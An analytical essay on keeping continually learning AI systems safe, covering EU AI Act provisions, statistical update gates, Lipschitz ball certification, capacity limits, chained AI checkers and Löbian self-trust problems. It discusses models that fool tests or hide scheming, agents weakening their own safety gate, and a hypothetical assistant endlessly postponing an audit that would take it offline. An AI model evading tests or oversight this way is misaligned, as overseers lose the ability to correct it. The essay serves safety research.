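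The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to put them through a conformity assessment before selling them and a new one after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. The think tank CERRE explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that performance changes from users' interactions can fall under this exception if they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with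 suitable measures.

These duties don't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for those the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, providers have no binding high-risk requirements to assess a system against, so the exception in Article 43(4) has little practical effect.

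Article 43(4) is looser than the method Feng and colleagues propose, since it does not itself require testing each new state against earlier ones. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider, because a broader assessment covers more later changes. Feng and colleagues made the same observation about the FDA's proposal. If an employer periodically retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, CERRE regards it as an open question whether the modification is substantial.

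Another of its examples shows a problem that testing each version of a single product can't detect. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the first's risk estimate to set its alarm threshold. The maker of the first system releases an update, well within its approved plan, that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores on a different scale from those used in its own validation, so it may perform worse even though it hasn't been changed.

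General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these rules. CERRE notes that they usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline from which to judge a modification. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, sees a larger difficulty if each user's copy learns separately, because there would be at least as many models as users and an audit before release would soon be out of date for all of them. He gives the example of an insurance agent whose use of a specialised tool gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The developer took effective precautions and the agent did not intend this, so it isn't obvious who should be liable. Regulators might respond by examining individual copies, which brings privacy risks, or by regulating how developers allow their models to change, which is closer to the FDA's approach. Either is easier if the copies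 learn on the developer's own servers, where somebody can hold back an update until it has passed, than if they learn on users' own computers, where there is no such point of control.

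## Limiting in advance what an update can do

A developer who tests each version before release must keep testing for as long as the system learns. Some researchers would rather restrict the updates a system may make and prove once that every permitted update keeps it safe. The developer then only has to check that each update is of the permitted kind. This would be a general proof of the inductive step, which Hubinger's proposals do not include. If the proof is right, the developer needs no error budget, because every permitted update is safe.

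The most ambitious case for this approach is that the alternative can't work. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that a gate that judges updates by statistical evidence will eventually either let through too many unsafe updates or reject almost every update. Parts of the preprint are wrong or overstated, but its main calculation is short and correct, and it helps show when a gate can keep working.

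### Two conditions on a gate

A system proposes a series of changes to its own weights, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$-th update if that update is unsafe, and $t_n$ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two things at once:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n = \infty.$$

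The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe updates finite, however long the system runs. The second rules out a gate that is safe only because it rejects every update.

The first condition guarantees only a positive chance that no unsafe update is ever accepted, although Scrivens describes a system that meets it as almost surely safe. Many of the preprint's figures use a total budget of 1. If every proposal were unsafe and the developer spread that budget evenly over a long run, the chance of accepting none of them would be about 37%. The 5% lifetime budget discussed earlier is much stricter.

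### Why good updates stop getting through

Suppose the gate bases its decision on some measurement $x$ of the proposed update, such as a test score. Safe updates produce $x$ with distribution $P^+$ and unsafe ones with distribution $P^-$. The likelihood ratio $\ell(x)$ is the number of times more likely that result is from a safe update than from an unsafe one. If the gate accepts whenever $x$ falls in a region $A$, then

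$$\delta = P^-(A) \quad\text{and}\quad t = P^+(A) = \int_A \ell \, dP^-.$$

In the simplest case, no result is more than 20 times as likely with a safe update as with an unsafe one. Then $t$ is at most $20\delta$. If all the $\delta_n$ add up to 0.05, the $t_n$ add up to at most 1, so the gate accepts at most one safe update on average over the system's lifetime.

Usually some rare results have very high ratios, so the argument needs Hölder's inequality, which bounds the integral of a product. For any $\alpha > 1$ it gives

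$$t \le \left(\int \ell^{\alpha}\, dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} P^-(A)^{1-1/\alpha} = C\,\delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The constant $C$ is finite as long as high ratios are rare enough. If the permitted error falls as $\delta_n = c/n^p$ with $p > 1$, the first condition holds and the bound becomes $t_n \le C c^{\beta}/n^{p\beta}$, which has a finite sum whenever $p\beta > 1$. Any $\alpha$ larger than $p/(p-1)$ makes $p\beta > 1$, so the second condition fails if $C$ is still finite at such an $\alpha$.

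The effect is severe at realistic budgets. If scores follow bell curves and safe updates average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones, the acceptance rates of safe updates add up to only about 0.55 under the shrinking allowance that Wu and colleagues use, $0.0304/n^2$. Even if every proposed update were safe, the gate would probably accept at most one before it effectively closed.

Scrivens also calculates the most that any such gate could achieve over a fixed number of updates, $N$, with a total budget $B$. For bell curves separated by $\Delta$ standard deviations, the best possible test accepts a good update with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best plan divides the budget equally, so the expected number of good updates accepted is at most

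$$U^*(N,B) = N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\right).$$

With a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, this ceiling is about 33 good updates accepted out of 10,000, 87 out of a million and 290 out of a billion. It keeps rising with $N$, but more slowly than any positive power of $N$.

The impossibility result has several exceptions. If the permitted error falls very slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, its sum is finite but the bound on $t_n$ no longer has a finite sum, and the best gate can satisfy both conditions, though the ceiling on $U^*$ still holds. An appendix to the preprint seems to rule out this exception by extending the impossibility to every error schedule with a finite sum, but the inequality it uses grows with $N$ and so proves nothing about an infinite sequence. The argument also fails if the evidence separates safe and unsafe updates perfectly, and may fail if updates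 come from a discrete set, such as weights rounded to whole numbers. If all possible updates are far from any danger, the developer needs no gate. Scrivens accepts that ordinary testing may be adequate for a deployment of 100 updates or fewer with a generous budget.

### Whether more trials get around the bound

All of this assumes that the evidence doesn't improve. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions only if the statistical distance between safe and unsafe evidence stays below a fixed limit at every step. But a developer decides how much evidence to collect. Averaging $k$ independent measurements reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so a separation of 1 becomes $\sqrt{k}$. The gate accepts half of the good updates once $\sqrt{k}$ reaches $-\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$. The table assumes that every proposed update is good and divides the budget equally.

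| Updates proposed | Most accepted with one measurement each, budget 1 | Most accepted with one measurement each, budget 0.05 | Measurements per update to accept half, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 7.6 | 29 |

With 29 measurements per update, an ordinary statistical gate could accept 500,000 good updates out of a million. Scrivens gives the same figure for the proposed alternative, but the gate achieves it with a budget twenty times smaller. The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, as it did for failure-free trials, so the theorem does not limit a gate that keeps collecting more evidence. Scrivens presents the finite ceiling as holding even when distributions change, but the formula contains a fixed $\Delta$, and the ceiling rises with $\Delta$.

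The preprint's second argument is that a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise unsafe updates would need a number of examples that grows as $n^{2p}$. With $p = 2$, the tenth update would need 10,000 times as many as the first. However, the derivation starts from a formula for how many examples are enough, so it doesn't prove that fewer would fail. A gate that tests the candidate directly doesn't have to learn from past updates.

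The experiments in a companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), illustrate the difference. The main test system was a network with 240 weights that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Eighteen classifiers tried to predict, from the weights or summary statistics about them, whether the robot would hit an obstacle after an update to the network. None met both conditions. One classifier, trained once on 200 examples, accepted 37% of unsafe updates and 42% of safe ones, which is little better than chance. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Failure was nearly inevitable, because a classifier with a constant error rate fails the first condition by definition.

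Scrivens then compared three gates that simulated the modified controller's behaviour. All three accepted unsafe updates when they could run only partial simulations. With access to the full simulation, two of them accepted no unsafe updates and still accepted some good ones. Scrivens acknowledges in the preprint that these two were in effect running the test that defined safety. Running that test takes a lot of computation, but developers do the same when they test a model before release.

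More trials stop helping when some unsafe updates pass every test. Suppose that one in 1,000 unsafe updates produces exactly the same test results as a good update, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested. Write $w$ for that fraction. Whatever region $A$ the gate uses, $P^-(A)$ is at least $w P^+(A)$, and therefore

$$t_n \le \frac{\delta_n}{w}, \qquad \sum_n t_n \le \frac{1}{w}\sum_n \delta_n.$$

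With $w = 1/1000$ and a lifetime budget of 0.05, the gate can accept at most 50 good updates on average over its lifetime. Running more trials or using a slower error schedule doesn't change this. A developer could accept more if unsafe proposals were known to be rare, since $\delta_n$ only counts when an unsafe update arrives. But test results can't show how often a model that fools the tests arises. So a developer whose tests are sound need not worry about Scrivens's theorem, but a similar and stricter limit applies where the concern is deception.

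### Accepting any update close to a verified checkpoint

The preprint's alternative is a gate that ignores test results for individual updates. The developer checks one set of weights $\theta_0$ thoroughly and measures how far it is from being unsafe, which is its margin $m$. For the robot, $m$ is the closest that the controller comes to any obstacle over a list of 100 journeys. The developer also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that moving the weights by a distance $d$ shifts the robot's path by at most $Ld$. The gate accepts new weights $\theta$ if

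$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < r, \qquad r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then shifts by less than $L \cdot m/L = m$, too little to reach an obstacle. The accepted weights form a ball of radius $r$ around the verified ones, and every point in the ball is safe.

In the robot experiment, Scrivens found a margin of 0.326 and estimated $L$ at 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. All 200 random changes within that radius were safe. The gate then accepted all 500 updates in a series of small random updates, with no false approvals. Each decision took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

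The ball gate is a binary decision rule, since it accepts an update when the update's distance from the checkpoint is below a threshold. According to Scrivens, the theorem applies to any binary decision rule, but it does not apply to this one. The theorem assumes that any region containing some of the safe updates also contains some unsafe ones, and the ball contains none. So the preprint's contrast between "classification" and "verification" is misleading. A gate can have no false approvals and still accept good updates if somebody has established that a whole region of updates is safe, and a classifier with that knowledge would do equally well.

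Even when the constant is right, the guarantee covers only the listed journeys and only the model's weights, so the gate would accept anything a chatbot wrote to its memory store.

### What the GPT-2 test measured

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights. The updates changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of 147,456 added weights, after a short round of training on Wikipedia text. Scrivens defined safety as keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, below twice its starting value of 16.3, so an updated model counted as unsafe at 32.6. A model trained to help poisoners could easily pass this test if it still wrote grammatically.

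All 50 random changes inside the ball passed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. Outside the ball, 8 of 100 changes failed. The preprint concludes that the boundary is meaningful and that the bound is tight.

The numbers don't support either conclusion. The margin was 16.31 and the estimated constant 0.168, so the formula gives a radius of about 97. The experiment used a radius of 2.53, because Scrivens capped it at half the length of the adapter's weight vector "for meaningful demonstration". The tests therefore covered less than 3% of the certified radius. A radius of 97 is about 19 times the length of the whole adapter vector, and random changes of that size would probably break a language model. If any of the eight failures lay within 97 of the checkpoint, the method had certified an unsafe update. Inside the smaller ball, perplexity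 hardly changed and the remaining margin never fell below 16.26, so the tests never came close to using up the margin.

The constant was probably too small because Scrivens estimated it from random directions. The experiment changed the weights in 100 random directions, measured how much perplexity changed, and applied a safety factor of five. With 147,456 dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically about 384 times smaller than the slope in the steepest one. For a function that is roughly linear near the checkpoint, even the largest of 100 random probes would probably underestimate the steepest slope by a factor of more than 100. Real training also follows whichever direction most improves the training objective, rather than a random one.

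A developer can derive the constant mathematically, which makes the guarantee valid but the ball very small. With provable constants on the robot controllers, Scrivens found that the radius fell from 0.009 for a network of 84 weights to 0.00003 for one of 17,408. For a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the preprint's formula gives a radius per layer of 0.00018 at the size of GPT-2, enough for three or four training steps. At the size of a model with seven billion weights, it allows about two steps. These figures are probably too generous, because the full derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the amount that later layers could amplify a change, and the simplified check omits this.

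### What it costs to move the ball

A fixed ball also limits how much a model can ever learn, because every accepted version stays within $r$ of the first one. When Scrivens let the robot controller improve as far as it could inside its ball, it gained about 3% and used 95% of the radius. The gate still satisfies the second condition, which counts accepted updates and doesn't measure improvement. Feng and colleagues closed the same loophole by counting benchmarks instead of approvals.

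The updates must also be tiny. A random update that changes each of $d$ weights by about $\sigma$ has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so larger networks need smaller changes per weight to stay inside the same radius. In the 240-weight controller, updates that changed each weight by 0.00033 were accepted about half the time, while updates of 0.01 per weight, the size used in the original problem, were accepted less than once in a million.

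When the model reaches the edge of the ball, the developer has to check the new weights in full, measure their margin, estimate a new constant and draw a new ball around them before the model can go further. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. Over ten successive balls, the 240-weight controller improved by about 10%, but its margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 as it learned to pass closer to obstacles.

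How well this works depends on whether improving performance also improves safety. For a simulated robot arm, safety meant keeping reward above a threshold, so better performance was automatically safer, and the balls mostly grew as the arm learned. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and learning almost stopped. One of the five runs with obstacles also accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks. A valid constant rules out any false approval, so the estimated constant must have been wrong in that run.

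The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7.6 billion weights, about 1.26 million of them in a trainable adapter. The ball's radius was 0.011. Over 200 training steps, the distance check alone was enough to accept 158 updates, and the other 42 needed a full check and a new ball. The model counted as safe if it passed ten hostile prompts, and it passed every time. The model finished 234 radii from where it began. Checking took about 21 minutes, compared with an estimated 100 without the method.

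A second run used 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The distance check accepted 151 updates, and 20 of the 49 full checks rejected the model. The final model scored 0.98 where 1.0 was required, so it did not count as safe. This couldn't have happened if the gate had worked as described, because each accepted model should have been either fully checked or inside the ball of a checked one. Either the distance check let an unsafe model through or the run continued from a version that had failed. Scrivens nonetheless says the guarantee doesn't depend on which safety test the developer uses. Part of the problem may be that a model either refuses a prompt or doesn't, so the pass rate changes in jumps and has no Lipschitz constant.

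Ball chaining is best understood as a way to test less often. In the Qwen runs, the model needed a full check roughly every four or five steps instead of at every step. That is a useful saving, but each check can still wrongly approve an unsafe model. If the system never stops learning, the number of checks has no limit, so it is again hard to keep the total chance of a wrong approval within a fixed budget.

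### Limiting what a learner can become

A developer can also limit which models a system could ever become. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that may change their own architecture, memory, tools and learning rules as well as their weights. They ask when such an agent can still learn reliably, meaning that a known number of examples is enough to get close to the best available predictor, whatever the data look like.

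Whether a good fit to the data is evidence of learning depends on the model's capacity. Statisticians often measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of data points for which a family of models can reproduce every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. A model that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labels on $d+1$ points. With 50 examples and a polynomial of degree 49, it fits the examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. An agent that raises the degree each time its score improves will eventually reach a degree high enough for this to happen.

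Wang and colleagues prove that reliable learning survives self-modification if and only if the capacity of everything the agent could reach, taken together, stays below a fixed limit. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A single fixed program gives only one answer to each question, so its VC dimension, a measure of capacity, is zero. But an agent that could replace itself with any program would have unlimited capacity.

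They propose a rule with two gates. An update must pass both:

- Validation: its error on held-out data must be lower than the current version's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of measurement and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement the developer wants.
- Capacity: the new family of models must lie inside a reference family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most $K$.

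If the measured errors are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, every accepted update lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. Suppose the current version's measured error is 10%, $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point and $\tau$ is half a point. A new version is accepted only if its measured error is 7.5% or less. Its true error is then at most 8.5%, while the current version's is at least 9%.

Unlike a series of separate tests, the rule lets the developer reuse the same validation data for any number of updates without using up more of an error budget, because the accuracy guarantee covers every model in the reference family at once. The method of Sun and colleagues needs fresh data for each candidate. However, the rule's reference family and thresholds must not depend on the validation data, and the developer needs all of that data at the start. The number of validation examples required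 grows in proportion to $K$ and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Leaving out constants, an $\varepsilon$ of one percentage point requires about 130,000 examples when $K$ is 10, and about ten trillion when $K$ is a billion.

That makes the rule hard to use with large language models, whose capacity is at least comparable to their number of weights. If the architecture is fixed and only the weights change, the reachable capacity is already finite. The theorem's condition then holds without any extra rule and gives the developer almost no practical assurance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often work far better than these worst-case bounds predict. The theorem is more useful for agents that keep adding tools, code or stored examples. An agent that stores every question it has seen with its answer can reproduce any set of labels, so its capacity is unlimited unless somebody limits the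 size of the store.

The rule also means that learning on any fixed task eventually stops, because each accepted update must lower the error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 10% and the best model in the family has an error of 4%, a $\tau$ of half a percentage point permits at most 12 updates. This conflicts with Scrivens's requirement of infinitely many accepted updates, but it seems reasonable, since an agent has no reason to keep changing once it has learned a task. A continual learner usually needs to change because the task or the data change, and the proofs don't apply directly to that case because they assume that all examples come from one fixed distribution. Wang and colleagues say that changing or interactive data would need different mathematics.

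Another of their results limits how much training can happen in total. Training moves the weights in steps, and the bound on the expected gap between performance on training data and on new data grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes and shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. For the bound to keep shrinking as data is added, the total step size can grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so ten times as much data adds only a fixed amount to the allowed total. The proof assumes that the training schedule doesn't respond closely to individual examples, which excludes many self-adjusting agents. Restricting the update rule so that the influence of old experience fades is more useful for forecasting a system's behaviour.

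As with an error budget, the agent must not be able to change the gate, because weakening it may be the most useful update available. Wang and colleagues propose making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to preserve the same capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the last gate.

### The property that the proofs preserve

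The proofs establish little about a system's goals. Scrivens assumes that a "safety oracle" can already tell safe updates from unsafe ones, and each experiment uses a specific test as the oracle: whether the robot avoids the obstacles, the arm's reward stays above a threshold, the perplexity stays low, or the model passes a list of prompts. In the 2025 paper by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, the preserved property is the ability to learn accurately from examples. A system with bad goals could have this ability in full, and might even be more dangerous because of it.

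In the position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), argue that a self-modifying agent should remain "teachable", meaning that after any permitted series of changes it can still absorb corrections and apply them generally. If its capacity has grown far beyond the number of corrections people can supply, it may treat each correction as a special case by stopping only the particular behavior someone complained about. An agent could also give less weight to human feedback but the same weight to task rewards, and still look competent.

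Teachability is closer to what the inductive argument needs, because it concerns how the system will respond to new information. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring it, for example by giving the updated agent a fixed batch of corrections and checking how much its behaviour changes on related cases. They would reject any update that lowers the result below a set minimum. They present teachability as an addition to good behaviour, since an agent can be easy to correct and still do harm before anyone corrects it. An agent that readily learns from its users' corrections may also learn from an attacker's.

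The evidence so far is slight. In a small synthetic experiment that they call a toy illustration, Wang and colleagues compared a classifier that stopped training at a limit with one that trained for more than twice as long. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same batch of corrections then improved the first by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44, but the spread in each result was more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Both classifiers also came from the same family of models, so the experiment varied the amount of training but not capacity.

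To apply a ball or a capacity limit to goals, a developer would need a number for how close a model is to having unacceptable goals, and a proven limit on how much each update could change that number. Nobody has either for a large language model. Even with both, the guarantee would depend on the first checkpoint. If that checkpoint were deceptive but behaved well on every listed scenario, the gate would accept every model in the ball around it.

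## Letting earlier versions check later ones

An inspector can look for bad goals by questioning a model, reading its reasoning and searching for inputs that make it misbehave, without measuring how close the model is to having such goals. People can't do this for every update of a system that learns continuously, but a copy of the system perhaps could. Under this proposal, a version that researchers have found trustworthy inspects its slightly changed successor, which inspects the next version, and so on for as long as the system learns.

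### Why a small step might be enough

The main advantage is that the inspector never has to check a model much more capable than itself. In the procedure Hubinger analyses, the next model learns to imitate a team made up of a person and the earlier model. That same team does the inspecting, so the inspector is always at least as capable as the new model's target.

Hubinger sees two ways for this to fail. First, the new model may surpass the team if it finds a more compact way to do what the team does. Developers need it to find one, because a model that costs as much to run as the whole team is not competitive. Second, even a stronger inspector may miss a bad goal if hiding one is easier than finding one. Hubinger thinks this depends heavily on the inspector's transparency tools. The opposite risk is that training produces models so opaque that none ever passes inspection.

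Part of the guarantee disappears when a system learns from its users, because the new version is no longer imitating the team that will inspect it. A coding model may learn a technique from an expert user that neither the old version nor its human partner knows. The developer then has to rely on the update being small, but a small change to the stored state can cause a large change in behaviour, as when a one-line memory note lets a certain user skip the confirmation step.

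A more ambitious version of the argument relies on a chain of simulated experts. The first AI system does what a good human researcher would do in three months. Copies of it together build and check a system that can do six months' work, copies of that system build and check one that can do a year's work, and so on. Twelve doublings take the chain from three months to about a thousand years. People could not restrain the last system, but they wouldn't have to if each simulated expert were honest and able to judge the next one. People's main job would be to make sure the first one isn't faking.

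The chain of checks may fail at several points. Some work can't be split up because each step depends on the last, so ten copies with three months each may not manage what one researcher could do in six. Developers can train a model on tasks that are easy to grade, but judging a successor's goals is hard to grade. The first simulated expert might already be scheming, and if developers train it until the signs disappear, they may only have taught it to hide them. Discarding the model and trying a different training method is safer, though a developer who does this often enough will also select models that hide scheming well.

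Supporters expect honest checkers to correct small faults before they add up. Suppose each update adds an error $e$, and the checker removes a fraction $c$ of whatever deviation $d_n$ has built up:

$$d_{n+1} = (1-c)\,d_n + e.$$

If each update adds $e$ units of deviation and the checker removes a fraction $c$ of the total, the deviation levels off at $e/c$. With $e = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the system never drifts more than ten units from where it started. But the checker must measure deviation from a fixed reference. If the checker has drifted as far as the model it examines, it detects no deviation to correct, so $c$ is zero and the deviation grows without limit.

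### A frozen checker or an updated one

A frozen checker stays as trustworthy as it was when researchers examined it, provided that each inspection starts from the same stored state. However, it gradually falls behind the system it inspects. Suppose the learning system becomes 0.1% more capable with each update, and the checker can reliably inspect systems up to 20% more capable than itself. Nobody can measure capability this precisely, but with these figures the checker would last about 182 updates, or 38 days at Cursor's pace of one every five hours. The checker also has no information about software or events that appeared after it was frozen. A developer can add this information to its context, but then the checker is learning too, from material that an attacker may have written.

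An updated checker keeps pace with the model, but someone has to verify its updates too. In the simplest arrangement, each version checks the next, and one mistake can do lasting damage because a bad version that passes will check its successor. A frozen checker that makes the same mistake is still sound, and has another chance to detect the problem in the next version.

A developer could therefore keep one checker for as long as it can check new versions reliably, and replace it only after a much more thorough examination that involves people. If a checker lasts 182 updates, Cursor's schedule would require about ten replacements a year, instead of 1,750 if the checker were replaced at every update. If each replacement has a 1% chance of being bad, the developer has about a 90% chance of getting through a year without a bad one. With a replacement at every update, that chance would be practically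 zero. This resembles Hubinger's sketch, in which an old version oversees its successors for a limited number of steps. Confidence still falls over time, though more slowly, and the chance of ten years without a bad replacement is only about 37%.

The checker also needs more than "acceptable" behaviour. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, so an acceptable checker could approve everything. The property that each version passes on must include being an honest and competent judge of whether the next version has the same property. This definition refers to itself, and logicians have known since the 1930s that a system can trust its own reasoning only within strict limits.

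### The Löbian obstacle

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley studied these limits before large language models existed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a compact version of the problem:

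1. An agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may propose a better action, together with a proof in a formal theory $T$ that its expected value is at least as high as the default's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.
2. The component proposes replacing the agent with a new version of the same design. The agent can't list everything that the new version will do, so it needs a general proof that the new version's actions will be at least as good as its default.
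3. The new version will act only on proofs in its own theory, $T'$. The agent therefore needs to know that whatever $T'$ proves is true. Writing $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ for "$T'$ proves $\varphi$", it needs $\Box_{T'}\varphi \to \varphi$ for every relevant statement $\varphi$.
4. Suppose the new version uses the same theory, so that $T' = T$, and let $\varphi$ be the statement $0=1$. The formula now amounts to the claim that $T$ never proves $0=1$, which means that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

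So the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe successor. The designers can see that the successor is safe because they believe $T$ proves only true things, but the agent can't use that argument when reasoning within $T$.

Löb's theorem extends this to every statement. If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. To see why, take a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent, in $T$, to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Such self-referring sentences exist in any theory with enough arithmetic. The proof then runs as follows:

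- $T$ can reason about its own proofs, so from the definition of $\psi$ it proves $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
- $T$ can also check that a proof is a proof, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$. Together these give $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
- By assumption $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
- But $\Box\psi \to \varphi$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$. It can then verify that proof, which gives $\Box\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows.

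A theory that assumes all of its own proofs are correct therefore proves everything, including that the safe default is the worst action available.

### Trust that weakens at each step

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_7$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_6$, which can approve one that reasons in $T_5$. After seven rewrites the agent is using $T_0$ and can't justify another rewrite by this method. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this satisfactory, but it is sufficient for a training run of known length. A developer who plans 1,000 updates can begin with $T_{1000}$. A system that learns indefinitely will eventually reach $T_0$, whichever of these theories it starts with.

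An endless supply of such theories would be useless, according to a result that Yudkowsky (2013) credits to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only "nonstandard" models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. This means none of the theories is true of the ordinary numbers, and an agent that used one could prove that some process will finish when it actually runs forever.

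But an endless chain is possible if the trust covers only certain statements. Fallenstein and Soares cite an infinite series of sound theories, each of which trusts the next about claims of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a computer can settle each $\psi(\ell)$. One such claim is that, for every time $\ell$, the AI has not destroyed the world by time $\ell$. If a claim like this is false, someone can find that out at a specific time. A promise that something will eventually happen, however, can go unfulfilled forever without failing at any particular time.

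### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, at any time. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, an identical version faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or find a good argument that some later version will. It concludes that somebody will press the button either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

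An assistant that is updated every night could keep postponing a safety audit it is supposed to run at some point, because the audit would take it offline for four hours. Each version would trust its successor to share its commitment to the audit and arrange it, so postponing for one night would seem harmless. After a year, the assistant would have postponed the audit 365 times, though no single night's decision would look worse than any other.

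An agent that reasons in ZFC and can't trust its successor presses the button, because it can't prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

According to a reply in the Alignment Forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the reasoning fails because it has an inductive step but no base case. It would have one if the universe were finite, or if the first agent built in an order of succession that had to end, and then somebody would press the button. Stepwise verification doesn't automatically have this problem because it starts from something researchers have established about the first checkpoint, and each step carries an existing fact forward. The procrastinating agent relies on something a later version has yet to do, so it needs a last version, or at least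 a deadline.

Penalizing delay has a similar effect. Fallenstein and Soares do this with discounting, which gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. Suppose the button yields one unit of reward a day from the day it is pressed, and each day counts for 90% of the day before. Pressing at once is worth 10 units in total. If a version is claimed to achieve at least 9, it can wait one day, but after two missed days the most anyone can still achieve is 8.1. The claim is visibly false by then, so it is the kind that an endless chain of theories can pass on. Fallenstein and Soares present this as a partial solution and consider a fully satisfying one an open problem.

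### Trust based on probabilities

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring proof, and an agent that assigns probabilities might do better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner whose probabilities for mathematical statements behave like market prices. Each statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount.

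Logical inductors have a form of self-trust that a proof-based agent can't have. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If the reasoner learns that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it now considers the statement at least about 95% likely, even if it seemed improbable before. An exact version of this rule would fail for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below one half". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be one half or more, the exact rule would have it consider the sentence at least 50% likely, but it should conclude that the sentence is false. The theorem avoids this contradiction by letting the reasoner use its later probabilities only with limited precision.

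The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), also shows how far this trust extends. A logical inductor comes to believe that its underlying theory has no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a computer program can specify, but it never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of every length. For a chain of checkers, this would be like trusting the process for the next million updates without ever being sure about every future update.

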